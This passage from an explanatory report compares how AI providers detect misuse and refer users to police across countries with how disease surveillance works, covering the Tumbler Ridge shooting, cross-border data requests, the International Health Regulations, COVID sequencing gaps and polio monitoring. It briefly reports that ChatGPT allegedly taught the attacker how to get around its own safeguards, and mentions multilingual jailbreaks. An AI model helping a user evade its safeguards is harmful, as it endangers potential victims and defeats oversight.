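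A company would choose the high-priority languages partly by number of speakers, much as in the invented example. The Forum also wants it to consider where dangerous groups are active and which languages attackers might exploit. A language with a million speakers could therefore matter even if it brought in little money. The Forum recommends testing jailbreaks in even more languages, since an attacker can switch to any language in which the safeguards are weak.

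These are recommendations, and the Forum does not report how many languages its members have added since February. Anthropic's September 2026 refusal tests included Hindi but no other Indian language, and Anthropic did not present the tests as a result of the commitments. The language commitment also covers models and evaluations, so a company could meet it without hiring any investigators who read Tamil.

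## What happens when the user or victim is in another country?

A provider can ban a scammer within minutes of confirming a fraud, but it cannot search a building, freeze a bank account or arrest anyone. Only states can do these things, and usually only within their own borders. The "Wrong Number" scam had operators in Cambodia, an American provider and targets who read Kinyarwanda, most of whom probably lived in Rwanda. Shutting it down permanently could have required police in all three countries.

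### What a provider can do alone

A provider can refuse a request, ban an account and look for linked accounts without help from any government. It can also warn other companies, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case. But these measures affect only the user's access to online services. A scammer banned from ChatGPT can switch to another model and keep the same phone numbers, bank accounts and list of victims.

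A provider also may not know who the user is. The name on an account can be false, and the payment card can be stolen. A bank or phone company could often identify the user, but it will usually release customer records only to the police. If someone is in danger, only local police or emergency services are likely to reach them in time.

Providers have some reason to be more careful about calling the police than about banning accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). A user who wins an appeal gets the account back, but if a provider wrongly reports someone to the police, that person's home might be searched, which no appeal to the provider can undo.

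### Blocking a country

Providers also decide which countries to serve. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A firm in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner therefore cannot use Claude, even if all its staff work there. Anthropic said that some groups had been getting around the earlier rules through subsidiaries abroad, which could use its technology to further military applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

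A country block screens customers by their location or their company's ownership, whereas misuse detection examines what they are doing. The block shuts out a student in Shanghai who wants help with algebra, but it doesn't stop fraudsters in supported countries or people who hide their location.

OpenAI published a case involving one such user in February 2026. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, although ChatGPT is not available in China. One of the users had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The country block had failed to keep this user out. The refusal worked, but OpenAI learned how large the wider operation was only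 from status reports the same user had asked ChatGPT to edit.

Blocking access from a country can also reduce what a provider sees. The lack of American products in China has encouraged the growth of Chinese models. When people switch to those models, American companies have no record of how they use them, and they can still defraud people abroad.

Excluding people by nationality is even harder than excluding them by location. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about a way to bypass their security features. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, Americans included, and said this was the only way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026).

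### How a referral works

The police never hear about most banned users. Before referring a case, the provider has to decide that it is serious enough, choose an authority and work out how much information it may share.

OpenAI's test for violence is whether a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk. Anthropic's privacy policy is broader. Since 8 July 2026, it has allowed Anthropic to give personal data to law enforcement if the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, or to deal with fraud or other illegal activity. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that the previous version already allowed disclosure to protect someone's safety or prevent fraud, but the new one explicitly mentions law enforcement and adds harm to property. The policy permits but does not require Anthropic to report such cases, and it does not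 cover content that Anthropic processes for business customers.

An invented example shows why the threshold for referring users to police is hard to set. Suppose a provider reviews 1,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and two of the users will go on to attack someone. With strict criteria, the provider refers 20 accounts, including one attacker's. With looser criteria, it refers 200, including both attackers'. The looser criteria give police a chance to stop another attack, but they also bring 179 more people to police attention who would not have attacked anyone.

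The provider then has to choose which authority to report to. In the "Wrong Number" case, Cambodian police could have arrested the operators, Rwandan police could have warned people there, and American investigators could most easily have obtained OpenAI's records. A report to any one of them might never have reached the others. A provider that relied on an account's apparent location could also pick the wrong country; it would have looked for Moonshot's customers in Singapore and Japan.

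The US government has a stronger claim on Anthropic's findings than any other government. It lifted its June restrictions after the company agreed to conditions that included reporting any malicious activity to the US government, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that DW describes. Anthropic is not known to have promised this to any other government. If it found a fraud aimed at Kenyans, it would have to tell the US government under the agreement, but the Kenyan government might depend on Anthropic or US officials to pass the warning on.

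How much a provider may share depends on the danger. OpenAI may disclose a user's data without a court order if it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is needed to prevent it (OpenAI, 2026). A threat to a school could meet that test, but an ordinary romance fraud would not, even if it took the victim's life savings.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

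On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, including five pupils at the local secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities", as BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports, but had not told the police.

An automatic system had flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had then considered banning it and referring the case to police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not referred the case because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Peak, the conversations described several scenarios involving gun violence, and several employees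 had urged senior leaders to alert Canadian police.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police would have had about eight months to act, but they might have found no grounds for an arrest or a search.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who returned, but the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then shared that account with the police.

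Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. They wanted new ways for the company to alert police to dangerous conversations and threatened to consider changing the law if it did not come up with any, as Osman (2026) reported. Two days later O'Leary set out what the company would do:

- OpenAI had already relaxed its referral criteria, so that a case could qualify even if the user never mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases.
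- At the ministers' request, it would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automatic systems flag possible violence.
- It would direct users in distress to helplines and other support in their own country or region.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The letter dated the change only to the past several months, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date, so it is unclear whether the looser criteria were in force before the attack.

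More serious allegations followed in September, when the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026), the article reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. If the report is accurate, the model failed as well as the referral process, but OpenAI's detector and reviewers had still found the attacker's account in time for a referral.

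The detector flagged the account and people reviewed it, so better language coverage would not have helped. OpenAI could easily have contacted the police in Canada, which has close ties with the United States. The failure came between confirming a danger and telling someone who could act on it, a step that published counts of misuse leave out.

Canada also had enough influence to demand changes. Its ministers could summon an American company and credibly threaten it with a new law, and within two days the company had promised direct contacts. A smaller or poorer country might not be able to get a meeting. The new referral criteria are not limited to Canada and could protect people elsewhere, but a reviewer who decides that a user in Malawi is dangerous still needs a contact there.

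### When the police ask for evidence

Police investigating a crime can also ask a provider for its records. American police can get basic account details with a subpoena but need a warrant for conversations. For police elsewhere, the procedure depends on which part of the company serves the user. OpenAI's Irish company serves people living in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American company serves most others. Kenyan police would therefore deal with the Irish company if they were pursuing a fraudster who lived in Germany, and with the American one if the fraudster lived in Cambodia.

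Foreign police can send OpenAI an order from their own country. The company may accept it if the same order would bind a local company and if complying is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Otherwise the police need help from the American government, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Investigators send the request to a central office in their own country, which forwards it to the US Justice Department. American prosecutors then ask a US court for an order, and the records go back through the same offices. Police in a country without such a treaty can use letters rogatory, which are formal requests from one country's courts to another's.

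Police can ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they pursue a treaty request, and can extend the period by another 90 days. A request that takes more than 180 days could therefore arrive after the data has been deleted.

American authorities can more easily reach data in other countries because a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, lets them order American companies to hand over data even when it is stored abroad.

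When a foreign authority sends a request to Google's American company, any disclosure must be consistent with US law, the requesting country's law, Google's own policies and the principles of the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, rights organisations, academics and investors that sets standards for handling government demands. Anthropic requires valid legal process except in emergencies, and its policy gives no separate rule for foreign governments. If the request concerns a business customer, Anthropic will generally ask the police to approach that customer first. This makes sense when the suspect is one employee of a large bank, but not when the customer itself is running the fraud.

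All three companies normally tell users about a government request, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. OpenAI and Google specify that they do this before handing over any data. Innocent users can then object to the request, but the notice also gives scammers time to destroy evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many requests they receive. The figures in brackets show how many led to a disclosure.

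| Company | Period | Account details | Conversations and other content | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's older reports and its *Trust & transparency* page show that requests to the company rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months. That is still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Police may not yet think of chatbot records as evidence, or may not know how to ask for them. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests. It does not explain the other nine, which might have been weak or about people who had no account.

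Neither company breaks these numbers down by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether police in Kenya or Indonesia have ever obtained anything. The figures also cover only cases where a government approached the company, so they exclude referrals.

Google's totals are much larger because they cover products such as Gmail as well as AI. Governments made 236,520 requests in the first half of 2024, and Google disclosed some information in 82% of them, according to its *Global requests for user information*. Google could identify only 2,667 requests as coming through diplomatic channels such as treaties. The true number may be higher, because a foreign request that goes through an American court can look like any other American order.

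Better national figures exist for requests to online platforms in the European Union. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Asked Google, Meta and Six Other Platforms for User Data* (2026) summarises them from a report by Europol and Eurojust, the EU's police and judicial agencies. Portuguese authorities made 4,012 requests to eight platforms in a year, and 59% succeeded, compared with an EU average of 76%. Portugal made five emergency requests, while France made 19,186. France has only about six times as many people, so the two countries' police probably use the emergency procedure very differently.

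Such a large difference between two wealthy EU countries that share much of their law shows that a formal right to ask for data is not enough. Officers also have to know that the procedure exists and how to write a request that a company will accept. New EU rules that took effect on 18 August 2026 let authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider established in another. This should make the process more uniform within Europe, but countries outside the EU cannot use the rules.

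### One address for child abuse reports

Providers have much less discretion over child sexual abuse material. US law does not require them to search for it, but they must report any apparent cases they become aware of to one organisation, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC works out which jurisdiction each case seems to fall under and makes the report available to police there, including in other countries. So a reviewer at OpenAI does not have to decide whether the danger is imminent or find the right police unit in, say, Manila.

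Far more cases go through this system than through the police requests in the table. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079.

Detecting child abuse images also depends less on language. Anthropic found 12,614 of its cases, or 84%, by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known abuse images. The fingerprint is the same whether the uploader writes in English or Khmer. A classifier for previously unknown material detected another 2,018. Only 193 reports concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Finding those often requires understanding a conversation, so some of the difference may come from missed cases, though people may also upload known images more often.

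Neither company publishes which countries these reports related to, and the totals do not show how many led to an investigation. A central clearinghouse gives the provider a place to send reports, but a police force that receives thousands of them and has five investigators must still leave most unopened. The police may also need further records from the provider, which they must request through the treaty process.

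Governments could set up a similar clearinghouse for other kinds of AI misuse, but its cases would be much less clear-cut. Almost every country bans child sexual abuse material, and investigators can often recognise it from the file alone. Fraud may be visible only across many accounts, and countries disagree about which political posts are criminal. Sending every suspected case to the user's local police would be dangerous in countries where the police arrest government critics.

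### When the police are the danger

A provider that reports a user to an abusive government could get that person imprisoned or killed. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal a user's politics, religion, sexuality and friends, so even a justified report about one person might expose others. Sometimes the police themselves misuse AI, as in the Chinese campaign against critics abroad, and reporting the misuse to them would only warn them that the provider had noticed.

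OpenAI and Google address part of this risk in their rules on government requests. OpenAI requires legal process to be consistent with international human rights norms, and Google applies the Global Network Initiative's principles. These conditions let the companies refuse an order that is legal in the country that issued it.

The emergency rules may be a weak point. OpenAI's policy attaches its human rights condition to ordinary legal process and does not repeat it for emergencies, although the company assesses each emergency request individually. A government might tell OpenAI that a strike organiser is planning a bombing and ask for the organiser's conversations within the hour. If true, the claim would fit the emergency exception because it describes a danger of death. To check it, OpenAI would need someone who knew the country's politics and could quickly reach an independent source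 there. Providers are therefore most likely to be fooled in countries where they have few staff or contacts.

Notifying users of government requests gives them only limited protection. OpenAI can withhold notice in an emergency and must withhold it where the law prohibits notice, and a government that wants to keep its requests secret can pass such a law.

The policies also contain little about how a provider decides whether to share information with a government that hasn't asked for it. OpenAI's request policy does not cover such referrals, and O'Leary's letter discusses them only for Canada, where the main worry was that the company had told the police too little. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent harm but does not list governments the company would refuse to send reports to.

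A provider that never contacted the police in repressive countries would also harm people there, who would lose protection from ordinary fraud and violence because of how their government behaves. In the invented example, the looser criteria sent 179 more harmless people to the police. Most of them might face an awkward conversation if the police are trustworthy, but if the police use torture, the same criteria could do far more harm than the one extra attack they might prevent. A single worldwide threshold is therefore hard to defend.

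When the user and the victim live in different countries, a provider can sometimes avoid the problem by contacting only the victim's government. OpenAI could warn Japan about a campaign against its prime minister without informing the Chinese police. If both people live under the same abusive government, the provider may have nobody safe to contact and can do little more than ban the account.

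## How unequal is disease surveillance between countries?

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data to find outbreaks and guide the response. Like AI misuse detection, it works only if people in several organisations pass on what they find. Researchers have measured inequality between countries in much more detail for disease surveillance than for AI misuse detection, and governments have spent two decades writing rules to reduce it.

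### From the patient to the WHO

Suppose a farmer catches a new virus from livestock. The farmer has to reach a clinic, and someone there has to notice that the illness is unusual and take a sample. A laboratory needs the right test to identify the virus, and has to send the result to the national health agency. The agency has to recognise the danger and tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency that warns other countries. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, the WHO would learn of about one such case in three, compared with one in 32 if each step worked half the time.

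Disease detection often fails at an early step. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 2.5 doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 43.8 in Europe, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 3* (2026). If a farmer with a new disease never sees a doctor or nurse, a good laboratory in the capital can't identify it. If the clinic has only a malaria test, the staff may record the illness as malaria. In both cases the official count of the new disease stays at zero, just as it would in a country without the virus.

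Weak surveillance tends to produce disease counts that are too low, but it can also produce rates that are too high. In 92 countries with data for 2023, the median share of *E. coli* bloodstream infections that resisted an important group of antibiotics was 45.1%. In the 23 countries that tested most relative to their population, the median was 16.5%. Part of the difference may be real, but the UN Statistics Division notes that countries with little testing may test mainly the most severely ill patients, who have often already taken antibiotics.

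### What countries owe each other

The International Health Regulations of 2005 are a binding agreement that requires each of 196 states to detect, assess, report and respond to serious health risks. The agreement also requires the WHO to run a global early-warning system and help countries that ask for support.

Officials assess an event against four criteria: whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If it meets at least two, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

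The WHO can also ask a government about an outbreak it has learned of from other sources, such as the press. It sent 255 such requests in 2025. Governments answered 61% of them within 24 hours and the other 100 or so later or not at all. These figures come from a WHO report summarised in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). If a government fails to answer, the WHO cannot fine it or send inspectors without its consent.

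The system worked well in a hantavirus outbreak on a ship in 2026. The United Kingdom notified the WHO and other countries, Cabo Verde helped evacuate three patients, and Argentina and Chile gave five laboratories reference material for tests, according to the WHO director-general's speech in Rev's *World Health Assembly in Geneva*. But an outbreak on a ship gives other countries little reason to stop trading with the country that reports it.

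### How countries score themselves

The Regulations also require every state to report each year on its own capacities. The WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool (SPAR)* collects the answers, which cover 15 areas such as surveillance, laboratories and emergency management. For 2024, 195 of the 196 states took part. The average scores were:

| Group | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
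| Europe and Northern America | 76 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 74 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 72 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 64 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 62 |
| Oceania | 57 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 49 |
| All developed regions | 77 |
| All developing regions | 59 |
| Least developed countries | 49 |

Surveillance had the highest world average of the 15 areas, at 80. The UN Statistics Division does not break that score down by region or list a score for laboratories, so the gap between rich and poor countries in either area could be wider or narrower than the overall gap. Surveillance may score well partly because donors like to fund it. Ramakrishnan reports that during talks on the Regulations, poorer countries complained that foreign assistance favoured surveillance over the capacity to respond.

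A health ministry that grades itself has reasons to score too high, which makes the minister look competent, or too low, which may help attract aid. After the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO therefore added voluntary Joint External Evaluations, in which international experts visit a country and review its capacities with national officials. The WHO supported 20 of these in 2025, according to its *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2026). At that rate, visiting every country once would take almost ten years.

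Self-assessments therefore cover nearly every country and are more up to date than external evaluations, which are more independent but may be several years old. The two also use different indicators, so a country's self-assessed score of 70 can differ from an external score from four years earlier even if both were accurate.

A more direct test is how quickly a country handled a real outbreak, though this leaves out outbreaks that nobody found. The 7-1-7 targets give a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the health authorities and seven days to complete the first steps of a response. In 2025 the WHO assessed whether it could reconstruct these times for past outbreaks in 17 African countries.

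### Inequality in coronavirus sequencing

The coronavirus pandemic produced unusually good evidence on one part of disease surveillance, genetic sequencing. An ordinary test shows whether a person has the virus, but laboratories need to read the virus's genetic code to identify a new variant. Laboratories around the world shared these sequences, with the date each sample was taken, through a database called GISAID.

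*Global disparities in SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance* (Brito, Semenova and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 8.9 million sequences from 189 countries, covering March 2020 to February 2022. It measured the share of reported cases that each country sequenced and the time between taking a sample and submitting its sequence.

High-income countries sequenced 3.53% of their 232.7 million reported cases, while low- and middle-income countries sequenced 0.35% of their 199.1 million. More than nine in ten sequences therefore came from high-income countries. High-income countries submitted about 25% of their sequences within 21 days, compared with 5% for low- and middle-income countries.

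The poorest countries fell further behind in sequencing. Between the first and second years of the pandemic, the weekly share of cases sequenced rose 22.5-fold in lower-middle-income countries and 15-fold in upper-middle-income countries. Low-income countries made no major improvement, and their median delay rose from 71 to 109 days.

Income did not fully determine how much a country sequenced. The Gambia sequenced 9.3% of its cases, about twice Japan's 4.6%, although both countries had few cases for their population. Countries that spent more on research and development tended to sequence more, as did those that had already been sequencing influenza viruses. These are only correlations, but the link with influenza suggests that it helps to have a working laboratory before an emergency.

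The number of sequences determines how early a country can notice a variant. If a laboratory sequences n randomly chosen cases in a week and a variant makes up a share p of all cases, the chance of finding it at least once is about:

P(found) = 1 − e^(−n × p)

The average low-income country sequenced 10.3 cases a week in the weeks when it sequenced any. That many sequences give a 40% chance of finding a variant that makes up 5% of cases (n × p is about 0.52). A few large programmes raise these averages, so the table also applies the formula to the median.

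| Income group | Mean sequences per week | Chance of finding the variant | Median sequences per week | Chance of finding the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 40% | 5 | 22% |
| Lower-middle | 89 | 99% | 10 | 39% |
| Upper-middle | 147 | 99.9% | 17 | 57% |
| High | 1,717 | Almost 100% | 98 | 99% |

Judging by the median, middle-income countries would also often miss a variant responsible for one case in 20, although the mean shows a serious problem only in low-income countries.

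Brito and colleagues used Denmark's unusually complete data to simulate weaker surveillance. With 5% of cases sequenced and a seven-day delay, the system always found a variant before it reached 100 cases. With 0.5% sequenced and a 21-day delay, it did so 34% of the time. With 0.05% sequenced, it did so only 4% of the time even with a seven-day delay, so speeding up a very small programme would achieve little.

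The tenfold gap in sequencing probably understates the inequality, because it is based only on reported cases. Low- and middle-income countries have about five times as many people as high-income ones but reported fewer infections, partly because they tested less. *SARS-CoV-2 diagnostic testing rates determine the sensitivity of genomic surveillance programs* emphasises that sequencing depends on testing.

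Suppose two countries each have 100,000 infections. One detects 1% of them and sequences 5% of those, which gives it 50 sequences. The other detects 30% and sequences 0.5% of those, which gives it 150. The first country sequences ten times as large a share of its detected cases but has a third as many chances to find a new variant.

### Which gains survived the pandemic?

Ohlsen, Hawksworth and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data* (2022) that differences in sequencing coverage and speed between richer and poorer countries persisted in 2020 and 2021, even though worldwide capacity grew quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

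African countries still have much of their new capacity. Forty-eight can sequence genomes and 52 have some monitoring of wastewater or other environmental samples, according to the GHS Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026). Early detection and reporting improved in 53 countries. Africa's average score for overall preparedness rose from 32.4 out of 100 in 2021 to 41.5 in 2026, according to the GHS Index's *2026 Africa Health Security Index* (2026).

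These programmes vary in maturity, and a country that owns a sequencing machine may lack the chemicals or staff to use it every week. The new laboratories also create risks because their number is growing faster than the ability to run them safely. African countries averaged 18.2 out of 100 for biosafety.

The world average in countries' self-assessments has stayed around 64 since 2021, which shows no worldwide improvement. The African gains are consistent with this because the two scores cover different countries and capacities. Support for the system has also shrunk. According to Ramakrishnan, an oversight committee raised concern that the WHO had lost 23% of its emergency workforce.

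### Omicron and the travel bans

In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa noticed an unfamiliar coronavirus variant. One clue in South Africa was that a common test, which looked for several of the virus's genes, kept failing to find one of them. The test was cheap and quick, but scientists needed sequencing to identify what had changed in the virus.

South Africa reported the Omicron variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, about two weeks after the earliest samples later found to contain it were taken. With the 109-day median delay in low-income countries, the first sequences would have appeared in late February 2022. Brito and colleagues note that the variant took less than a month to become dominant in South Africa, so such a late warning would have been almost useless.

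Other governments responded to the early warning with travel bans. Britain announced restrictions on flights from six southern African countries on 25 November. The next day the WHO named the variant Omicron, and the United States said it would bar most travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing the country for being good at sequencing.

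The bans had a reasonable purpose, since nobody yet knew how dangerous Omicron was and even a short delay could have given hospitals time to prepare. But Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa alerted the WHO. The United States did not impose a similar ban on the Netherlands. The bans therefore targeted the region that found the variant first, although it was already spreading elsewhere.

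The Regulations let countries go beyond the WHO's advice only if they have a scientific justification and restrict travel no more than necessary. Governments can disagree about what is necessary, and the WHO cannot penalize those that go too far.

### When reporting costs more than silence

An invented example shows the incentive this creates. Suppose a country that depends on tourism finds a new variant. Reporting it immediately would save the country $50 million in health costs, because foreign experts would help it respond sooner. It would also save other countries $1 billion. But if those countries respond with travel bans, the reporting country will lose $200 million.

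If bans are certain, the country loses $150 million by reporting, even though the world gains overall. If the chance of bans is one in four, their expected cost is $50 million and the country breaks even. Other countries could therefore make reporting worthwhile by using bans less often or by paying compensation.

A government can also avoid the decision by not looking for new variants. Concealing a laboratory result breaks the Regulations, and a scientist might leak it. Failing to fund the laboratory also falls short of a country's duties, but a poor country can truthfully say it has more urgent needs. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether fear of bans influenced the choice.

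Some evidence suggests that countries respond to this incentive. Brito and colleagues list stigma and fear of travel restrictions among the factors associated with late reports of new variants, along with researchers' fear that others will publish their findings first. They did not measure how much delay each factor causes. South Africa reported Omicron quickly even though it had faced travel bans after announcing an earlier variant, Beta, in December 2020, so scientific norms and public duty can outweigh the risk of new bans.

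Bans can also weaken surveillance directly. Laboratories in poorer countries often import their chemicals, and Brito and colleagues point out that border closures and travel restrictions can delay the shipments. A country that reports a variant may then find it harder to track the variant's spread.

### What changed in the rules

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the changes have bound most countries since 19 September 2025. Ramakrishnan reports that eleven countries rejected them. The WHO says the amendments create a new, higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee of states to support implementation. Each country must also designate a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, according to the WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025).

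Other amendments concern access to vaccines, tests and treatments. The WHO must now assess whether countries can obtain them during an emergency. Ramakrishnan found little information in the WHO's 2026 reports about whether it had done so. None of these changes compensates a country for the tourism or trade it loses by reporting an outbreak.

The WHO's member states adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It addresses another reason countries may not share what they find. A country that shares a dangerous virus helps companies develop vaccines that it may be unable to afford. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories in 2007 for this reason.

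In return, Article 12 of the agreement would put the fair sharing of benefits such as vaccines on an equal footing with the rapid sharing of pathogens. This system does not exist yet because governments have not finished the annex that will set out its details. The agreement cannot open for signature without that annex, according to the WHO.

Governments disagree mainly about what companies and laboratories must promise before they receive a pathogen or its genetic sequence. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that the annex cannot oblige states to share pathogens and sequences while letting users choose whether to give anything back.

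In July 2026 African countries and the European Union proposed rival systems for sharing pathogens and the benefits from their use. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO. They differ over where laboratories should keep pathogens and data, who may pass them on, and when a user begins to owe something in return. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, in which case the WHO would negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

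Sequences are especially difficult to control. A laboratory ships a virus sample to a particular recipient, who can sign a contract first, but anyone can copy a sequence from an open database. A company may need only the sequence to start designing a vaccine. Strict conditions on access would make it easier to collect what users owe, but could also slow scientists tracking variants.

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, had hoped to settle the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks by a year. In September, negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). On 13 November, governments repeated their commitment to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate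 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Even a finished annex would solve only part of the problem that Omicron exposed. A guaranteed share of vaccines would give countries more reason to send virus samples abroad, but the vaccines may take months to arrive, while a travel ban can begin the day after a country reports the virus.

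## How did polio eradication build surveillance in poor countries?

Since 1988, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) has built a network of informants, health officers and laboratories that reaches into some of the world's poorest countries. The WHO's partners in the initiative are Rotary International, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, UNICEF, the Gates Foundation and the vaccine alliance Gavi. The GPEI also uses a simple test to tell whether a country that reports no polio has none or isn't looking for it.

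Wild polio cases have fallen by more than 99.9% since 1988, and the wild virus remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to *Surveillance To Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication* by Kishore, Krow-Lucal and colleagues. Most outbreaks elsewhere come from the oral vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus. Where too few children are immune, that virus can spread from person to person and regain the ability to paralyse.

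### Looking for paralysis instead of polio

Fewer than 1% of wild polio infections cause paralysis, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Polio Outbreaks*. A common estimate is one in 200. At that rate, an outbreak of 200 infections has a 37% chance of paralysing nobody. Most infected people have no symptoms or only a mild illness, so clinics have little reason to suspect polio.

Health workers report every child under 15 who develops acute flaccid paralysis, in which a limb suddenly becomes weak and limp. Other infections and nerve disorders can cause it too, and a doctor can't reliably tell polio from these by examining the child. The virus multiplies in the intestine, as WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)* explains, and passes into the stool, where a laboratory can detect it.

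An officer collects two stool samples at least 24 hours apart, both within 14 days of the start of paralysis, when the virus is easiest to find. The samples have to stay cold on the way to the laboratory. If they leak or dry out, a negative result does little to rule out polio.

### Is anyone looking?

Limp paralysis from causes other than polio occurs everywhere at a fairly predictable minimum rate. A district that never reports any is therefore almost certainly missing children, and would probably miss a child with polio too. GPEI's *Global Polio Surveillance Action Plan 2025–2026* (2025) sets these minimum rates:

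| Place | Non-polio cases a year per 100,000 children under 15 |
|---|---|
| Americas, Europe, Western Pacific | 1 |
| Africa, Eastern Mediterranean, South-East Asia | 2 |
| Any country with endemic polio or an outbreak | 3 |

At least 80% of all reported cases must also have adequate samples, meaning two that met the timing rules and reached an accredited laboratory in good condition.

Suppose a district in a country with an outbreak has 400,000 children under 15. In one year it reports 14 cases of limp paralysis, none of them polio, and 10 of the children have adequate samples.

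| Measure | Target | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-polio cases | 4 × 3 = 12 | 14, or 3.5 per 100,000 | Pass |
| Adequate samples | 80% | 10 ÷ 14 = 71% | Fail |

The district finds enough paralysed children, but it reaches four of them too late or spoils their samples, so it can't rule out polio in those four. Officers would then take samples from three contacts of each of the four, and examine the four children again 60 to 90 days after the paralysis began to see whether any weakness remained.

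If the district had reported no cases, that would be very hard to explain by chance. With 12 cases expected, the probability of none occurring is about six in a million. But in a district with only 50,000 children, the expected number is 1.5, and no cases would occur in about 22% of years. GPEI therefore leaves out districts with fewer than 100,000 children when it counts how many pass.

Kishore and colleagues applied the two tests to 28 countries at high risk of polio in 2022 and 2023, using a minimum rate of two cases everywhere. Twenty of the countries met the national targets. Here are some of the results for 2023:

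| Country | Non-polio cases per 100,000 children | Adequate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 12.4 | 97.3% |
| Kenya | 3.2 | 88.0% |
| Indonesia | 5.8 | 73.3% |
| Niger | 5.6 | 76.9% |
| Papua New Guinea | 1.3 | 54.1% |

Papua New Guinea found no polio in either year, but it failed both tests, so that was weak evidence that it had none. In 2025 health authorities found a vaccine-derived virus there. It may have arrived after 2023, but the earlier records are too poor to show whether it did.

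National averages can hide local failures. Kenya passed comfortably, yet about 30% of its counties fell short of the target for samples.

### Informants and officers

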